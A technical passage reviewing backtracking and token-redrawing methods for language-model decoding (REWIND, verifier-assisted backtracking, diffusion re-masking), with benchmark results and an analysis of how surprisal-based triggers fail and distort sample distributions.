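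For step 5, the software scores each continuation by adding up 4 ln p − ln q over its tokens. Here p is the model's original probability for a token and q is its probability at temperature 0.25, which the model uses for writing. At that temperature, q is p⁴ divided by the sum of the fourth powers of all the probabilities. The p⁴ terms therefore cancel, and each position contributes

ln Σ pᵢ⁴

This is zero when one token has all the probability, and it falls as the probability spreads out. The rule therefore compares how certain the model was along the two continuations, over the length they share. If the new continuation scores higher, the software accepts it. Otherwise, the software accepts it with probability e^(new score − old score).

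For example, a position split 90/10 between two tokens scores −0.42, and one split 50/50 scores −2.08. If the continuations differ only in that respect, the software always accepts a change from 50/50 to 90/10 and accepts the reverse 19% of the time. Sometimes accepting a worse score is part of Metropolis–Hastings, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. REWIND omits the part of the formula that corrects for how it chooses the cut, so it only approximates that method.

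The rule never checks whether the answer is right. A false continuation that the model writes with great certainty scores well.

### REWIND's results

Ding and colleagues first tested whether entropy is related to error. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, wrote 20 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. On the 463 problems with both right and wrong solutions, average entropy was higher in the wrong ones 88% of the time. Average entropy was only moderately good at identifying whether a single solution was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.746. The highest entropy in a solution, which REWIND uses to choose where to cut, had an AUROC of 0.677.

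In the main experiment, the software tried ten cuts at random places in each block of text and then one cut chosen by entropy. The table shows three models' accuracy on the same 500 problems.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Tülu-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 48.1% | 44.2% | 55.4% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 66.8% | 44.8% | 57.0% |
| Random cuts only | 72.6% | 50.4% | 61.2% |
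| Random cuts and REWIND | 77.6% | 52.0% | 64.4% |

REWIND had the highest accuracy for all three models on all five benchmarks. Its largest gain over random cuts, from 16.7% to 26.7%, is uncertain because that benchmark has only 30 problems.

The full procedure generated 9.26 times as many tokens as a single solution, and random cuts alone generated 8.84 times as many, so guiding the cuts added little to the total. For the Qwen model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 improved results more than all the cutting and rewriting that followed, and it required no extra computation. The other two models gained much less from the lower temperature.

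Where the method cuts seems to matter. With the Qwen model, an extra cut at a random break raised accuracy only to 73.2%, and a cut guided by the entropy peak itself raised it to 74.2%. Skipping step 3 gave 75.0%. Accuracy varied by about two points between runs, so the full method's five-point gain is probably real, but the ranking of the variants is uncertain.

Per run, REWIND correctly answered 46 problems that random cuts alone got wrong, and missed 21 that random cuts got right. The remaining failures were of two kinds. In 14.8% of all problems, entropy had risen but the new continuation didn't fix the answer. In another 7.6%, the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence and entropy showed no clear spike, so REWIND had no useful signal.

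### Checking each token with a verifier

A separate verifier can catch confident errors because it doesn't have to rely on token probabilities. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) used a verifier to assess whether the text so far can still lead to a valid result. If not, the software deletes the last few tokens and generates the same number again with greedy decoding. It then returns to normal sampling, and can backtrack only a limited number of times.

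Checking early can greatly reduce the number of predictions needed. Suppose a model writes ten random binary digits and only ten zeros are acceptable. Writing whole strings until one passes takes 10,240 predictions on average, while checking each digit with a perfect verifier and redrawing it if it fails takes 20.

The researchers tested the method on the Dyck grammar, a formal language of correctly nested brackets. "[()]" is valid, but "([)]" is not, because the round bracket closes before the square one inside it. They trained a small model on 32-bracket strings that contained mostly round brackets, then gave it unfinished strings with mostly square ones. The verifier was a single layer that took the model's activations as input. The researchers trained it on 441 examples of the model's errors and 441 correct strings.

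| Sampling method | Errors in 10,000 completions |
|---|---|
| Full distribution | 462 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 240 |
| Full distribution, with backtracking | 200 |
| Top-p of 0.9, with backtracking | 179 |

Truncation removed nearly half of the errors without a verifier, which suggests that many came from sampling improbable tokens. Backtracking removed more, but it helped much less when truncation was already in use.

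Going back one token was often not enough to correct a mistake. When the researchers restarted the model just before a mistake, it completed 33.1% of the strings correctly. Going back one more token raised this to 36.6%, and going back eight raised it to 79.0%. The text before the error had evidently already made a mistake more likely.

Botta and colleagues also examined 225 errors that remained after backtracking, 222 of which were wrong closing brackets. They published details of 23 errors. In each, the wrong token was the model's most probable one, with a probability between 52% and 99.8%, and above 99% in four cases. A token with a probability of 99.8% has a surprisal of about 0.002 nats, so any limit low enough to catch it would also reject many correct tokens.

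The software had already used up its allowed returns to earlier tokens when these errors occurred, so they are not evidence that the verifier would have missed them. They are also not typical of all errors, because backtracking had already removed many others.

The method also helped CodeLlama, an open Meta model with 7 billion parameters, write tests for a short Python function. The share of requested tests that were both correct and different from one another rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. With a perfect rule-based verifier, the share was only 71.9%, so the main remaining limit was the model. Deleting ten tokens at a time instead of four cut the share to 62.2%, below the level without backtracking. A verifier this good may be hard to obtain for other tasks, where small errors in its judgements can build up, as Rohatgi and colleagues warn.

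### Re-masking in diffusion models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blank positions, called masks, and fill in several at each step, in any order. Common ones such as LLaDA and Dream never change a token after accepting it, as *Finish First, Perfect Later* (2025) points out. *Saber* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rechecks earlier tokens as the surrounding text fills in and re-masks those in which the model's confidence has fallen most. LLaDA solved 45.1% of a set of Python problems with Saber and 35.2% with Saber's re-masking turned off. The standard sampler, which fills one position at a time, solved 43.3% but took three times as long as Saber. Because Saber measures a change in confidence, it can withdraw a token that looked nearly certain when the model chose it. But it re-masks at least one token at every step, even if none is wrong. Later methods use training to correct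 tokens. *BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small trained component that picks tokens to re-mask, while *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) trains the model itself to revise them.

### The limits of surprisal as a trigger

Surprisal and entropy take little extra computation because they use probabilities the model has already produced, whereas a verifier needs training examples or a precise rule for what counts as valid. But many improbable tokens are harmless, and harmful tokens are often not very improbable, as with most of the chance-drawn cliffs described by Ko and colleagues.

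Each false alarm uses extra computation and can replace good text with bad. In Ding and colleagues' tests, some signals reduced accuracy. When they guided the extra cut by how low the top token's probability was, accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 72.6% for random cuts alone. They did not test surprisal or excess surprise. Excess surprise would avoid some false alarms, but it would still flag a good idea to which the model had assigned a low probability.

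Adjusting the threshold cannot solve the opposite problem, in which the model makes a confident mistake and neither signal detects it. Acting earlier does not help either. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) describes a method that intervenes at uncertain points before the model commits to a token, but a confident mistake does not occur at an uncertain point. *Once-More* (ICLR 2026) combines perplexity, a measure based on surprisal, with external feedback, which could catch errors that perplexity misses.

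### Changing the distribution

Redrawing tokens can also change how often valid texts appear. Botta and colleagues prove this with an example equivalent to a model writing the results of three fair coin tosses, at least one of which must be tails. Seven sequences are valid, so each should appear 14.3% of the time. A verifier that checks each toss rejects only a third head in a row, and the model then redraws only that toss. The sequence heads, heads, tails therefore appears 25% of the time, and each of the other six appears 12.5% of the time. Discarding the whole sequence and starting again would keep all seven equally likely.

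This matters when people want varied stories or use many samples to estimate how likely something is, but not when someone needs one working program. The effect on variety can be small. In the bracket test, ten completions of the same string included an average of 5.5 different ones with backtracking and 5.8 without it.

A rule based on surprisal alone can do far more damage. Suppose a model gives "Anna" a 20% probability as the name of a new character and gives 800 other names 0.1% each. If the software redraws every token with a probability below 1%, every new character will be called Anna.
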